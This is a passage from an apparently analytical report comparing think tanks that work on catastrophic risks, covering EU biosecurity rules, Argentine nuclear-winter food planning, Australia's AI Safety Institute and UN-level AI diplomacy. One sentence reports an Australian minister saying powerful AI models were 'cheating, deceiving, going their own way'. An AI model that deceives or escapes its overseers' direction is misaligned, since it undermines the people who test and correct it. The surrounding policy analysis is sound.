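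Johns Hopkins brought scientific standing and a well-known moderator, while Pour Demain brought a European partner that was already working on the Code. Sophie Peresson of IBBIS covered standards. According to the IBBIS report, countries have no common standard for DNA screening. The participants discussed principles that could shape later international rules. An event like this can introduce regulators to the people who build the models, but it creates no commitments.

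In Brussels, the groups presented biosecurity as good for business. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing Europe's biotech future* announced a workshop with the news outlet Euractiv on how biosecurity could "drive competitiveness". Speakers included Irene Sacristán Sánchez, who led the Commission's biotechnology unit and was helping to shape the planned Biotech Act. PYMNTS reported that she described Europe's strong safety rules as part of its competitive edge, and that other participants argued that good biosecurity wins the trust of the public and investors.

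Arguing that biosecurity helps European companies compete was a sensible way to reach officials whose main task was to help the industry grow. But some precautions cost more than any company will earn back from them, and if competitiveness is the only case for biosecurity, officials have a reason to drop those precautions.

The European Parliament was another route. Hildegard Bentele, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, led its report on the future of biotechnology and had worked with the hosts of a biosecurity roundtable held there. The report called for strong biosecurity safeguards, responsible access to synthetic biology tools and closer monitoring of risks, according to European Interest's *MEPs' advocate to strengthen EU biotech and biomanufacturing sectors*. The Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject on 10 July 2025 by 494 votes to 83, with 71 abstentions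 (European Parliament's *L'avenir du secteur des biotechnologies et de la bioproduction dans l'UE* (2025)).

These points are close to those in the joint briefing, and the roundtable gave its hosts a chance to explain them to the right person. But they are general enough that Bentele could have taken them from many other sources. Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, had warned about synthetic pathogens in his 2024 report to the Commission on Europe's preparedness, and the World Health Organization had identified DNA synthesis as a gap in the rules in 2022.

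### What the Biotech Act took up

The Commission proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. The EESC's *European Biotech Act and accompanying Directive on Genetically Modified Micro-organisms* (2026) notes that the Commission had promised the law in its political guidelines for 2024 to 2029. The partners therefore cannot have prompted the act with their briefing and could only influence its contents.

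EU Reporter's *Europe pushes to regain ground on competitors with new Biotech Act* (2025) lists safeguards against biological risks among the main parts of the proposed act, alongside investment, simpler regulation and AI. In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission also acknowledged that wider access to biotechnology creates new biosecurity risks, which was the briefing's starting point.

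The rest of the act is meant to help European companies catch up with foreign competitors, above all in China. In *Higher ambition for EU Biotech* (2025), the industry association EuropaBio welcomed the act as a "strong baseline" but regretted "a few notable absences". It also noted that this first part of the act deals mainly with health, whereas the Parliament had asked for a law covering all sectors (European Parliament, 2026). In *Biotech Act*, Meshaka (2026) argued instead that the proposal's faster approvals and lighter rules put competitiveness before precaution.

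Putting biosecurity into an industrial law was a compromise for Pour Demain and its partners. They gained a bill that the Commission, the Parliament and the industry all wanted to pass, whereas a separate biosecurity law might have been years away. But negotiators who want to reduce the burden on companies may see the safeguards as the obvious thing to cut. The Centre for Future Generations' own submission on the act also gave biosecurity a lower priority, listing it fourth after manufacturing, infrastructure and regulatory reform.

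The act was still not law in September 2026, when the Lisbon Council's *The European Biotech Renaissance* (2026) described it as upcoming. The partners can now help most by defending the details that their briefing left open. A duty to screen DNA orders works only if it covers every supplier, includes short fragments and is checked by someone assigned to do so.

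## National groups in Spain and Latin America, Norway, Australia and France

When Pour Demain and its partners asked for rules on synthetic DNA, the Commission had already promised a biotechnology law that could include them. In many countries no such law is planned, there are few local donors, and disaster officials may never have considered the risk a group works on. Groups there have had to adapt the methods used in London and Brussels.

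### The Spanish-language observatory

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) covers global catastrophic risks in Spain and Latin America. It grew out of a pilot project in Spain, during which the group, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, wrote a report on public risk management and signed a cooperation agreement with Madrid's city hall. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) dates the organisation's start to February 2023.

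*Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, JuanGarcia and colleagues, 2023) describes a team of four Colombians, two Mexicans and a Spaniard. The team included a geologist, a food engineer and a lawyer with 11 years in the public sector. They planned to work on food supplies in a nuclear winter, disease surveillance in Latin America and AI regulation in Spain, but they had only enough money for three months and spent it on the food supply work.

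Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (2023) examines a sudden loss of sunlight. A large nuclear war could set cities on fire and send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block the sun for years. A supervolcano or a giant asteroid could do the same with dust and ash. The paper cites yearly probabilities of about 1 per cent for nuclear war, 0.01 per cent for a supervolcano and 0.0001 per cent for a giant asteroid. Only a very large war would produce the worst case, 150 million tonnes of soot, so its yearly probability is well below 1 per cent. That much soot would cut the world's production of food calories by 80 to 90 per cent.

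The group compared Latin American countries by their supply chains, political stability, government effectiveness and ability to feed themselves in a nuclear winter. Argentina ranked above Uruguay and Chile because it could produce the most food. But without countermeasures, its harvests could still shrink by up to 73 per cent and more than a million Argentines could starve.

Four of the report's eight proposals concern supply and communication: plans for drinking water, legal rules for rationing, open trade, and clear public information to prevent panic. The others would increase the food available to people:

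- Use crops now fed to animals or turned into biofuel as human food.
- Plant crops that tolerate cold and drought, build simple greenhouses and farm unused land.
- Revive the seaweed industry and strengthen fishing.
- Convert paper mills and biofuel plants to make edible sugar from plant fibre, and grow protein from microbes that feed on methane.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales also identified who would have to act, narrowing a list of 110 offices in Argentina's risk management system to ten, including the national agricultural institute and the defence ministry's emergency coordination office. It wanted the government to set up a working group across departments, with named people in charge.

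*Resilient food solutions to prevent mass famine during a nuclear winter*, a journal article published in July 2024, estimates that the adaptations could raise Argentina's net food production in the worst case from 1,500 kilocalories per person per day, a famine level, to between 7,800 and 14,000, enough to feed the country three to six times over. That is what farms and factories could produce if everything worked. Argentina used 5 million tonnes of fertiliser in 2020 but made only 2.3 million. The 2023 report names Brazil and the United States as suppliers of nitrogen fertiliser, but the United States might well be a combatant in a nuclear war big enough to darken the sky.

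### What Argentina did with the proposals

The official response began well. In June 2023, Silvia La Ruffa, executive secretary of SINAGIR, the national risk management system, wrote a foreword to the report. She confirmed that the national disaster plan did not cover a loss of sunlight, invited the group to join SINAGIR's advisory council of civil society organisations, and hoped that its recommendations would inform the next plan. CLTR rarely has such a clear public statement from an official. Because the subject was also new to the plan, the group would have had an unusually strong claim to credit if Argentina had added it soon afterwards.

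The report was downloaded only 52 times in its first month, according to *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction*, an online summary by JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023). That matters little if the right official is among the readers, but La Ruffa's government lost the presidential election that November. Hoy Día reported that the next government decided to bring 12 separate emergency structures, spread over three ministries and the cabinet chief's office, under one agency. This made part of the group's map of responsible offices out of date.

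The new disaster plan, published in April 2026, covers 2025 to 2029. According to El Cronista's *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026), floods make up 60 per cent of the events it records. Climate Change Laws of the World's *National Plan for Disaster Risk Reduction 2025-2029 (PNRRD)* (2026) lists the plan's priorities as understanding risk, better governance, preparedness and recovery, which are too general to trace to any one group. SINAGIR's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026) lists threats by region, which suits floods and earthquakes better than a disaster that would strike every province at once.

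ORCG had hoped to maintain interest in the subject by running an exercise for Argentine decision-makers. In November 2024, it estimated in *Don’t Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* that the exercise would cost $55,000 to $85,000, and warned that most of its projects outside AI would probably stop without new donors. By 30 April 2025, ORCG was urgently appealing for at least $55,000 within a month. It had funding for its AI work but might have to end everything else, including its plan to get loss of sunlight added to Brazil's risk register and its work with Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica on an OECD framework for new critical risks. It is unclear whether the appeal succeeded.

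The AI work had better prospects because Spain had become a test site for the EU's AI rules. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023) examined which risks the trial should cover. ORCG later took part in several working groups on the Code of Practice, and its AI projects were funded through 2025. ORCG's web page *Husanjot Chahal* also lists a risk analyst who previously worked at OpenAI. The AI work therefore appears to have survived, but the state of the food and biosecurity work is much less certain.

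### Langsikt in Norway

Langsikt, the Norwegian Center for Long-Term Policy, is an Oslo think tank similar to CLTR and Pour Demain, but with the broader aim of getting Norwegian policy in general to take more account of the long term. Funnelfeedr's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*, a commercial company profile, lists a founding year of 2023, nine employees and revenue of 5.8 million kroner. That is about 640,000 kroner per employee before rent and other costs, which is low for Norway, so some posts may be part-time or the two figures may come from different years.

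The people behind Langsikt had been thinking about such work for some time. Five members of Effective Altruism Norway, part of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had written an article on policies to protect future generations. They called it a pilot project to find out whether they could contribute to the field. The people they thanked for advice included Eirik Mofoss and Aksel Braanen Sterri, who now lead Langsikt, and Max Stauffer and Konrad Seifert, who founded the Simon Institute in Geneva.

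A Norwegian think tank has an unusual advantage because the country's politicians already accept that the state should provide for later generations. The state saves much of its oil income in a fund meant to benefit them as well. The think tank is in a weaker position on AI because Norway, as a member of the European Economic Area, adopts most of the EU's single-market rules but has no vote on them. It can influence how the Norwegian government applies these rules, but it has to make its case in Brussels if it wants to change them.

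Jakob Graabak, who co-founded Langsikt and remains an affiliated senior adviser, is technology foresight director at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and works from Oslo, according to CFG's *Jakob Graabak*.

### The campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute

Good Ancestors is an Australian charity that works on pandemics, AI and other catastrophic risks, and devotes about 80 per cent of its effort to AI. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on counter-terrorism, the security of critical infrastructure and the response to Covid-19. His colleagues include Luke Freeman, who used to run the charity Giving What We Can, and Emily Grundy, a former AI governance researcher at MIT.

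CLTR mostly advises in private, but Good Ancestors deliberately combines insider and outsider strategies. It briefs ministers and officials while encouraging unions, church groups, youth advocates and the media to make similar demands. It noticed that officials sometimes said they had heard "similar" ideas elsewhere. This helps a campaign, because an idea seems more widely shared when it comes from several sources. It also makes Good Ancestors' influence harder to judge, since some of those sources may have got the idea from Good Ancestors and others may have reached it on their own.

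The campaign for an AI safety institute shows both methods. Australia had promised to create one when it signed the Seoul Declaration at the 2024 AI summit. In January 2025 Good Ancestors made an economic case to the treasury, arguing that Australians' worries about safety were slowing the adoption of AI. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) put the potential value of AI to the country at between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year by 2030. The range is too wide to be much use in judging the institute's own value, but the argument gave treasury officials a reason to care about safety.

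That April The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) appealed to Australia's reputation, noting that the country was the only signatory yet to meet its commitments. Around the same time Good Ancestors coordinated a federal election campaign under the name Australians for AI Safety. Experts signed an open letter asking the next government for a safety institute and an AI act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems. Good Ancestors' *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* describes a scorecard that showed voters where their local candidates stood on both proposals, and tools for writing to candidates who had not replied.

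After the election the experts wrote to the new industry ministers, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton. They presented the institute and the act as ways to win public trust and speed up adoption, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. Good Ancestors added smaller requests in a white paper, such as hosting the next AI summit.

The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. Sadler called it "one of the key measures experts have been calling for" in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), but the announcement did not include the AI act. HSF Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the institute would open in early 2026, work alongside existing regulators and join the international network of similar bodies.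 It is now part of the industry department, where it tests new models, supports regulators and helps shape Australia's position on international rules, according to Australia’s AI Safety Institute.

Good Ancestors can fairly claim some credit for the AI Safety Institute, because it called for one repeatedly and publicly before the government acted. But the government had promised the institute well before the election campaign, and breaking that promise would have embarrassed it among allies. Others were also pressing for action. *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), from Australia's trade union federation, the ACTU, recalls the federation's own campaign on AI, which was mostly about jobs and workers' rights. Good Ancestors' campaign probably just led ministers to keep their promise sooner.

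Good Ancestors also says it persuaded the government to change the rules of a fund so that grants could go towards global catastrophic risks. This claim is more distinctive because few other organisations would have asked for the change, but the charity says it cannot publish all its evidence.

Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported in January that Good Ancestors had polled 139 AI safety and policy professionals. They were excited about the institute but feared red tape would keep away the best candidates. In July, Charlton told a forum in Sydney that powerful models were "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" and called the institute a national testing capability. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, welcomed the change but wanted more ambition.

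Sadler had learned during his career how the Australian government makes decisions, which gave Good Ancestors knowledge that a foreign group could not easily have matched. But the charity struggles to raise money because of Australia's charity laws, the country's lack of major philanthropy, and foreign donors' preference for American and European groups. To help with this, it has proposed making donations for catastrophic risk reduction tax-deductible, and says government reviews have taken up the proposal.

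### What a French biosecurity group would need

France has a large defence establishment, nuclear weapons and strong life sciences. Yet a French biomedical engineer who wanted the country to take the most severe biological risks more seriously found few people, if any, pushing for this inside or outside government. The engineer and a colleague planned first to map French biosecurity work and the people with influence over it, then to act on the results if that looked worthwhile. They wanted precautions to match the scale of each threat, with far more attention given to an engineered pandemic than to a small laboratory accident.

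The French state does have expertise in biosecurity. In 2015 it created a national consultative council on the subject, which the Academy of Sciences runs jointly with the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), part of the prime minister's services. Braun (2026) describes the council as a "public think tank at the service of scientists and administrations". *La biosécurité à l'Académie des sciences* (Chapron, 2026) traces the history of the academy's own advice on biosecurity.

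An official council cannot do everything an independent group can. Noisette (2017), in *France*, reported that the council had written a classified study of new gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which it considered a real threat to national security. Secrecy may have been justified, since the study could help someone misuse the tools. But members of parliament and outside scientists cannot press ministers to act on recommendations they have never seen. An independent group could publish a version without the dangerous details, estimate what the proposals would cost and ask every year what had been done about them.

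A founder would first need officials who are willing to listen, and the SGDSN is the obvious place to look for them. Nils Braun, who works there on biological, chemical and explosive threats, discussed the misuse of research openly in *Revue des enjeux de sûreté, de sécurité et de dualité* (Braun, 2025). The engineer's contacts in public administration also advised presenting biosecurity as a matter of defence, because defence arguments carry more weight in France. This advice is plausible, though it rests on a few private conversations. Working more closely with defence officials could also limit what a group can publish, which would make it harder to show donors results.

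Language is a smaller obstacle for a French founder than for a foreign one, but working in two languages still takes time. Much of the research on extreme biological risks is in English, as are most appeals to specialist donors, while a deputy or a ministry needs a short text in French that refers to French laws and laboratories. The group would also need respected French scientists to vouch for it, because officials who can already consult the Academy of Sciences otherwise have little reason to listen to newcomers with foreign money. Earning that trust could take a year or more, and somebody would have to pay one or two salaries in the meantime.

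### Influential countries or neglected ones

Much of the case for France is that its decisions matter beyond its borders. A good French policy might spread to the rest of the EU and from there to other countries. For someone deciding where to found a group, the expected benefit is roughly

chance that the group changes a decision × effect of that decision on the risk.

A decision by a more influential country does more good. If a French decision did five times as much good as a Norwegian one, France would be the better place for a new group even if the group were only half as likely to succeed there.

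The engineer favoured the defence route partly because the EU leaves defence largely to member states. But for the same reason, French defence policy does not automatically bind other countries, which weakens the argument. A French group working on DNA screening or laboratory rules could spread its ideas to other countries through EU law, but it would have to deal with the same Commission officials whom Pour Demain and its partners already advise.

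ORCG argues for work in countries where catastrophic risks are neglected. Sevilla and colleagues argued that interest in these risks was growing in English-speaking countries but that they remained neglected elsewhere. ORCG's *Teoría de Cambio* adds that most of these disasters could begin anywhere and that no country can protect all of humanity, so every country has to be able to protect its own people. La Ruffa's quick response suggests that the first group in a country where the subject is neglected may also achieve more with its first report than a tenth group in London would.

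A neglected country may also lack donors, stable institutions or any real power over the risk, so neglect alone is not enough reason to work there. In its review of 2024, ORCG cited its own article on why Latin America could become important in AI governance, for reasons including a strong diplomatic tradition, technical talent and the possibility of attracting data centres. These are mostly hopes for the future, and ORCG spent much of its effort on AI in Europe, where the EU had just adopted a law covering the large developers and experts were still drafting the Code of Practice.

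Argentina has little say over whether a nuclear war happens, but its farms could feed millions of people afterwards, and the EU cannot write its rationing plan for it. Which Latin American country is the best place to start depends on what one measures. ORCG began with Argentina because of its farms. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the announcement of the new team, instead ranked countries by how much humanity's long-term prospects would improve if each fully prevented its own food shortages. He put Brazil first, at an estimated 0.041 percentage points, followed by Mexico at 0.036 and Argentina at 0.026. These estimates rest on many uncertain assumptions, but ORCG later proposed a campaign in Brazil too.

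There is also a case for action by countries that are neither very powerful nor very neglected. The Lowy Institute's *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge* argued that while international cooperation is weak, individual governments can lead by example and prepare for closer cooperation. It cited approaches from abroad, including the three lines of defence that CLTR had proposed in Britain. An Australian institute that tests AI models and shares its results with allies is a modest example of such leadership.

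On balance, groups that want to change the rules for AI developers should work where those rules are made. Disaster planning is a better reason to found groups in neglected countries, especially large agricultural producers, because each government has to do most of that planning itself. Biosecurity needs both kinds of group, because the EU and national governments share power over it.

The choice often depends on who is available. The French engineer thought more people should use their knowledge of their own country instead of moving to the United States because they expect to have more impact there. Sadler's years in the Australian public service would have been much less useful in Paris. A founder can also test interest in a country before committing to it, as the Norwegians did with an article and ORCG did with its pilot in Spain. If no official will take a meeting after a few months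 of such work, the founder has lost little and can try another subject or country.

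## Groups that work on international institutions or several governments

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer announced the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in March 2021 in Geneva, where nearly all countries have diplomats. They named it after Herbert Simon, an American scholar who studied how people make decisions with limited mental capacity. Stauffer and Seifert (2021) wrote in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* that the institute differed from existing groups mainly in working on international policy.

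### The Simon Institute's founding plan

The plan combined policy support, a network and research. Policy support meant training diplomats and officials to deal with unlikely but very severe risks, conflicting goals and too much information. One early project was a table-top exercise in which people who work on the Biological Weapons Convention talk through an imaginary pandemic. The network would bring together international civil servants and researchers in Geneva. The research would examine how policies change and what helps groups make better decisions.

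Stauffer and Seifert did not intend to make policy recommendations or run campaigns in the foreseeable future. They planned to hold their training with established partners, such as the UN's training institute and the Swiss mission, and to learn how the system worked before making any requests. CLTR took a very different approach two months later, when it published its costed proposals.

They worked with international bodies mainly because reducing catastrophic risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. If one country stops a pandemic at its source, all the others are safer without paying anything, so each has a reason to do too little. Some risks, such as nuclear war, also arise from relations between countries. Stauffer and Seifert added that similar groups worked mostly in the United States and Britain, so a newcomer could contribute more in Geneva.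 A group there can also meet diplomats from almost every government without leaving the city, and Stauffer and Seifert expected ideas to spread from Geneva to national capitals.

The public-good argument shows that countries need to cooperate, but they could do so outside the UN. A commenter on the institute's first-year review pointed out that New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, did not come from a UN process. The commenter also saw the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny budget as a bad sign, and could not find out how far the UN's development goals affected American aid spending. These are good reasons to doubt that the UN matters equally for every risk. Two governments could negotiate New START because they held most of the nuclear weapons. But an engineered virus could come from almost any country, so a biological agreement needs many more members.

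Stauffer and Seifert gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to show results. Their board would then decide whether they had succeeded, and it had the power to close the institute. Within 18 months they expected surveys and case studies to show that:

- policymakers used what they had learned in training,
- policymakers understood catastrophic risks better,
- researchers who cared about the long-term future understood international policymaking better,
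- people had improved their career plans, and
- the institute's research could pass academic peer review.

New think tanks rarely set a date on which they might have to close. But the institute's test was lenient, because the criteria did not include a change in policy and only peer review guaranteed an outside judge. Seifert conceded in the comments that the measures were fuzzy and said the institute would use its first pilots to establish baselines.

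### The first year and the move to AI

The Simon Institute reported 18 events with 504 attendees in its first year. The journal *Complexity* accepted one paper, while two other journals each rejected one. Covid-19 forced important UN meetings online, and the institute's long workshops did not suit that format. Many diplomats would also have needed security clearance to take part in the pandemic exercise. The institute concluded that it would have to bring the exercise to diplomats' own training programmes.

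The institute had more success with a dinner in November 2021, which brought Oxford biosecurity researchers together with senior delegates during a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's member states. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time, and a grantmaker in the field said it would have been worth about $50,000 to them. That suggests the institute provided a useful service, but the figure is only one grantmaker's view of the contacts, which may not lead to any policy change.

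The institute's biggest opportunity was *Our Common Agenda*, the 2021 report in which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set out plans for international cooperation. *Our Common Agenda* introduced existential risk into the UN's agenda, and the institute considered 17 of its 69 proposals directly relevant to its goals. The secretary-general's office asked the institute to help develop the agenda. But the institute credited the report's language on existential risk to Toby Ord and to staff of the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, who had personal contacts in that office. So researchers based elsewhere could influence a UN text without a Geneva think tank, at least if they had such contacts.

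It is unclear what the board decided in March 2023, but the institute continued and narrowed its work to AI that year. A year earlier, it had preferred to work on risk in general, partly to avoid looking partisan. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes the institute's current field as "frontier AI diplomacy", which covers the most advanced systems. The institute has given diplomats in Geneva a three-part series of briefings, taught courses in New York in English and French, and demonstrated AI systems live.

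It has also become less reluctant to recommend policies. In 2024 it commented on successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. In 2025 it made recommendations on the design of two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Work on new bodies is promising for a small specialist group, because a body is much easier to influence while governments are still designing it. But any influence would be even harder to trace than that of CLTR's comments on the British defence strategy, because so many governments can change or delete a sentence.

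### Private advice or public pressure

The founding announcement also started a discussion about insider and outsider strategies. Stauffer and Seifert had warned that public attention can easily backfire on an organisation too small to handle it. A commenter called MichaelA replied on 30 March that they seemed to be overlooking a third option, making specific recommendations privately to a few key people. MichaelA gave Alpenglow, as CLTR was then called, as one example.

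Seifert agreed that such private advice was compatible with the institute's approach. He said the research they had reviewed favoured insider strategies, because in the United States a campaign's success correlated with its advocates' connections and knowledge of institutions but not with its budget. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since campaigners may spend most where the opposition is strongest, and well-connected advocates may choose causes they expect to win. The finding about budgets also does not show whether protests work, because protests can be cheap. Seifert said the comparison deserved more scrutiny.

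MichaelA then suggested that campaigns sometimes create the opportunities that insiders wait for. Climate campaigners had probably given politicians a reason to act by making voters care about climate change, and marches had played a key part in the civil rights movement.

Seifert answered on 2 April that "public advocacy doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". He argued that politicians under pressure want to be seen doing something and choose whatever looks best at that moment, so campaigners should wait until somebody has worked out a good proposal that only needs a push. He also worried that a campaign starts to run independently of its organisers and is hard to redirect when they learn that they were wrong.

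The civil rights movement does not fit this neatly. President Kennedy proposed his main civil rights bill in June 1963, weeks after police had attacked demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama. The protests put a much stronger law on the agenda, so they did more than affect implementation. But lawyers and activists had been working on the remedies for years, so Seifert was right that it helps to have a proposal ready.

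Recent AI policy supports his view more clearly. In Australia, campaigners pressed ministers to create an institute that the government had already promised. In Britain, CLTR had spent a year promoting detailed emergency measures before the public became alarmed in autumn 2026. Even so, ministers might not have taken up those measures without the public alarm, which insiders could do little to create.

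The two also disagreed about whether voters matter to international organisations. Seifert said the institute dealt mostly with international civil servants, who have no voters to mobilise. MichaelA pointed out that UN delegates take their positions from governments, which do answer to voters, and thought public opinion had affected some countries' positions on nuclear weapons treaties. The objection is a good one, but a campaign to influence the UN this way has to succeed in several countries, which is more than a small office in Geneva can do.

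The most important crux is how much time is left. Seifert expected most of the institute's impact to come five to 20 years later, because established organisations are slow to trust newcomers. He accepted that a group with only one chance might as well try public advocacy. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the time for slowing down AI is probably short and that too few people are using it. Gates founded a grassroots group, so this is an advocate's view. If Gates is right, an insider group that starts building trust now may be too late, while groups that already have contacts, such as CLTR, can still use them.

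### Global Shield's work in several countries

Global Shield, an advocacy organisation based in Washington, tries to influence several national governments directly. According to Idealist's *Global Shield*, it seeks policies that address every kind of global catastrophic risk and adapts its advocacy to each country. Open Philanthropy, one of its funders, reported that it started with the United States and Australia.

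In the United States, Global Shield began with an existing law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022. According to the text on govinfo, the act requires the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of such risks. In September 2024 Global Shield held a summit where members of Congress, FEMA and RAND discussed how to carry out the act. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* adds that RAND published its assessment afterwards and that the homeland security department based its own report to Congress on it.

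Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* goes further and says that Global Shield drove action in Congress that led to RAND's assessment. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because the law had already required an assessment for 21 months by the time of the summit. Global Shield may have got more politicians to pay attention to the result.

In Founders Pledge's other example, Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of the government's continuity plans, which are meant to keep essential offices running in a disaster. This claim is more plausible because few organisations lobby on that subject, though it also comes from a funder.

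The Australian branch, Global Shield Australia, has to argue from different laws. Its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025) concentrates on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. If a serious incident threatens critical infrastructure and could badly harm the country, the act lets the government demand information and give binding orders. In a cyber incident, the government can also ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence agency, to intervene if the prime minister and the defence minister agree.

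CLTR complained in the same summer that British ministers lacked emergency powers over AI. Australia already had "last resort" powers over infrastructure, so Global Shield Australia asked the government to prepare to use them:

1. Set out when ministers might use the powers, with specific scenarios.
2. Plan for using them before a disaster as well as during one, since an AI failure could develop very fast.
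3. Tell companies in advance what to expect, without revealing classified details.
4. Rehearse with the companies that run the infrastructure.

The submission also notes that Australia has no national risk assessment and asks officials to include catastrophic scenarios in their yearly review of infrastructure risks instead. A British group could have asked for another entry in the UK's existing national assessment. Global Shield can therefore bring its general aims and knowledge of the risks to a new country, but it has to redo much of the legal work.

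The Australian powers, like those CLTR wanted in Britain, would give the government little control over foreign AI developers. An order to disconnect an AI system from an Australian power station could work well without stopping the same model from running elsewhere.

Global Shield Australia was still following the act in May 2026, when its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Proposed Amendments* (2026) responded to planned changes to ministers' powers to direct companies. Good Ancestors had been working on catastrophic risks in Australia for longer, so an international organisation can open a branch where another group is already active.

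### How national and international groups compare

| | National group, such as CLTR | Simon Institute | Global Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | One country's ministers, officials and parliament | Diplomats and UN staff | Politicians and officials in each country where it works |
| Main lever | Laws, budgets and emergency plans | Wording of agreements, design of new bodies, training | National laws and plans, with common aims across countries |
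| Speed | Hours in an emergency, often years for a reform | Usually years, because many governments must agree | As fast as each national government |
| Knowledge of local law | Essential, and built up over years | Less important until countries carry out an agreement | Essential, and needed again in every new country |
| Who can hold it to account | Its board and donors, and officials who can stop listening | Its board and donors, and diplomats who answer to their capitals | Its board and donors, and officials in each country |
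| How success shows | A clause, a budget or a tested plan | A passage in a UN text, or better-informed diplomats | Adopted measures in more than one country |

Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, describe existing diplomatic processes as slow and fragmented, and blame geopolitical competition, private interests and low trust, among other things. The UN's follow-up to *Our Common Agenda*, which Guterres published in 2021, was slow too. The Simon Institute expected the main summit on it in September 2023, but UN members moved the summit to 2024. National reforms can be just as slow. Britain took four years to produce its analysis of chronic risks after engineers recommended a separate assessment. Governments have the biggest speed advantage in an emergency, because they can act alone, while an international body must first get its members to agree.

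International work is slower, but its wider reach partly makes up for the delay. If only one in 20 of the UN's 193 members acted on a recommendation, that would still be nine or ten countries, more than most national groups could influence. That would be a great success for disaster planning, but rules for AI developers would achieve much less if those countries included neither the United States nor China.

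None of these groups is accountable to voters, but a national group is easier to check because local journalists and members of parliament can compare its proposals with a published law and ask ministers whom they met. A briefing for diplomats in Geneva has no comparable audience at home to check it. The Simon Institute's board included academics from outside the field of existential risk, so it could in principle do some of this checking, but others would learn little from its conclusions unless they were published.

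Getting a passage into an international agreement is also an earlier step than getting a clause into a national law, because governments may still have to ratify the agreement, pass their own laws and pay for the work. National groups are better placed to help with those steps, so an international group's success can depend on people in national capitals whom it never meets.

### Bletchley and the spread of AI institutes

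A national group could have international influence without working through international institutions if governments readily copied each other. Britain provided a good test of this in 2023. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, and governments met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The meeting was the first in a series of summits. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) traces the series through Seoul and France, and Switzerland will continue it in 2027.

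One government brought the main AI powers together in five months, far faster than the UN's process. The declaration was quick to negotiate partly because it required little of its signatories.

Sunak had announced the British AI Safety Institute a week before the summit. The United States announced its own institute on the summit's first day. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed that November. The institutes held the first meeting of an international network the same month.

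The institutes' similar names and tasks suggest that governments were copying a model, but the dates do not show that Britain prompted every institute. American officials must have prepared theirs before the summit began. Governments had also watched ChatGPT become popular after November 2022, and many would have wanted their own experts anyway. British influence is clearest in Australia, which promised its institute at the Seoul summit, part of the series that Britain had started. The pressure on Australia came from the international meeting as well as from Britain's example.

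Britain and the United States, where the model began, then changed their institutes' names and priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and emphasised threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime over bias and free speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to work with companies on voluntary testing and protect them from burdensome foreign rules. The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

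These changes were a smaller defeat for groups concerned with extreme risks than the new names suggest. Both governments kept testing whether models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the American office survived under a president much more hostile to regulation. But a country that had copied the institutes in 2023 would have got testers without the legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The EU gave its AI Office that power through legislation.

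Bletchley therefore supports a limited version of the claim that national policy spreads. Other governments adopted something cheap and voluntary that gave them technical expertise and a place in an international network. They have less reason to copy a law that costs money or restricts companies. ORCG, for example, recommended that Spanish-speaking countries consider laws like the American act on catastrophic risk, but those countries may not follow the recommendation. A British think tank could also claim credit for the foreign institutes only to the extent that it had influenced Britain's own decision.

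Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its upcoming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek global guardrails against loss of control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Both signed the Bletchley declaration, which left them free to develop AI as they liked, whereas effective guardrails would have to restrict their companies.

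## Who pays for these organisations, and what it does to their independence

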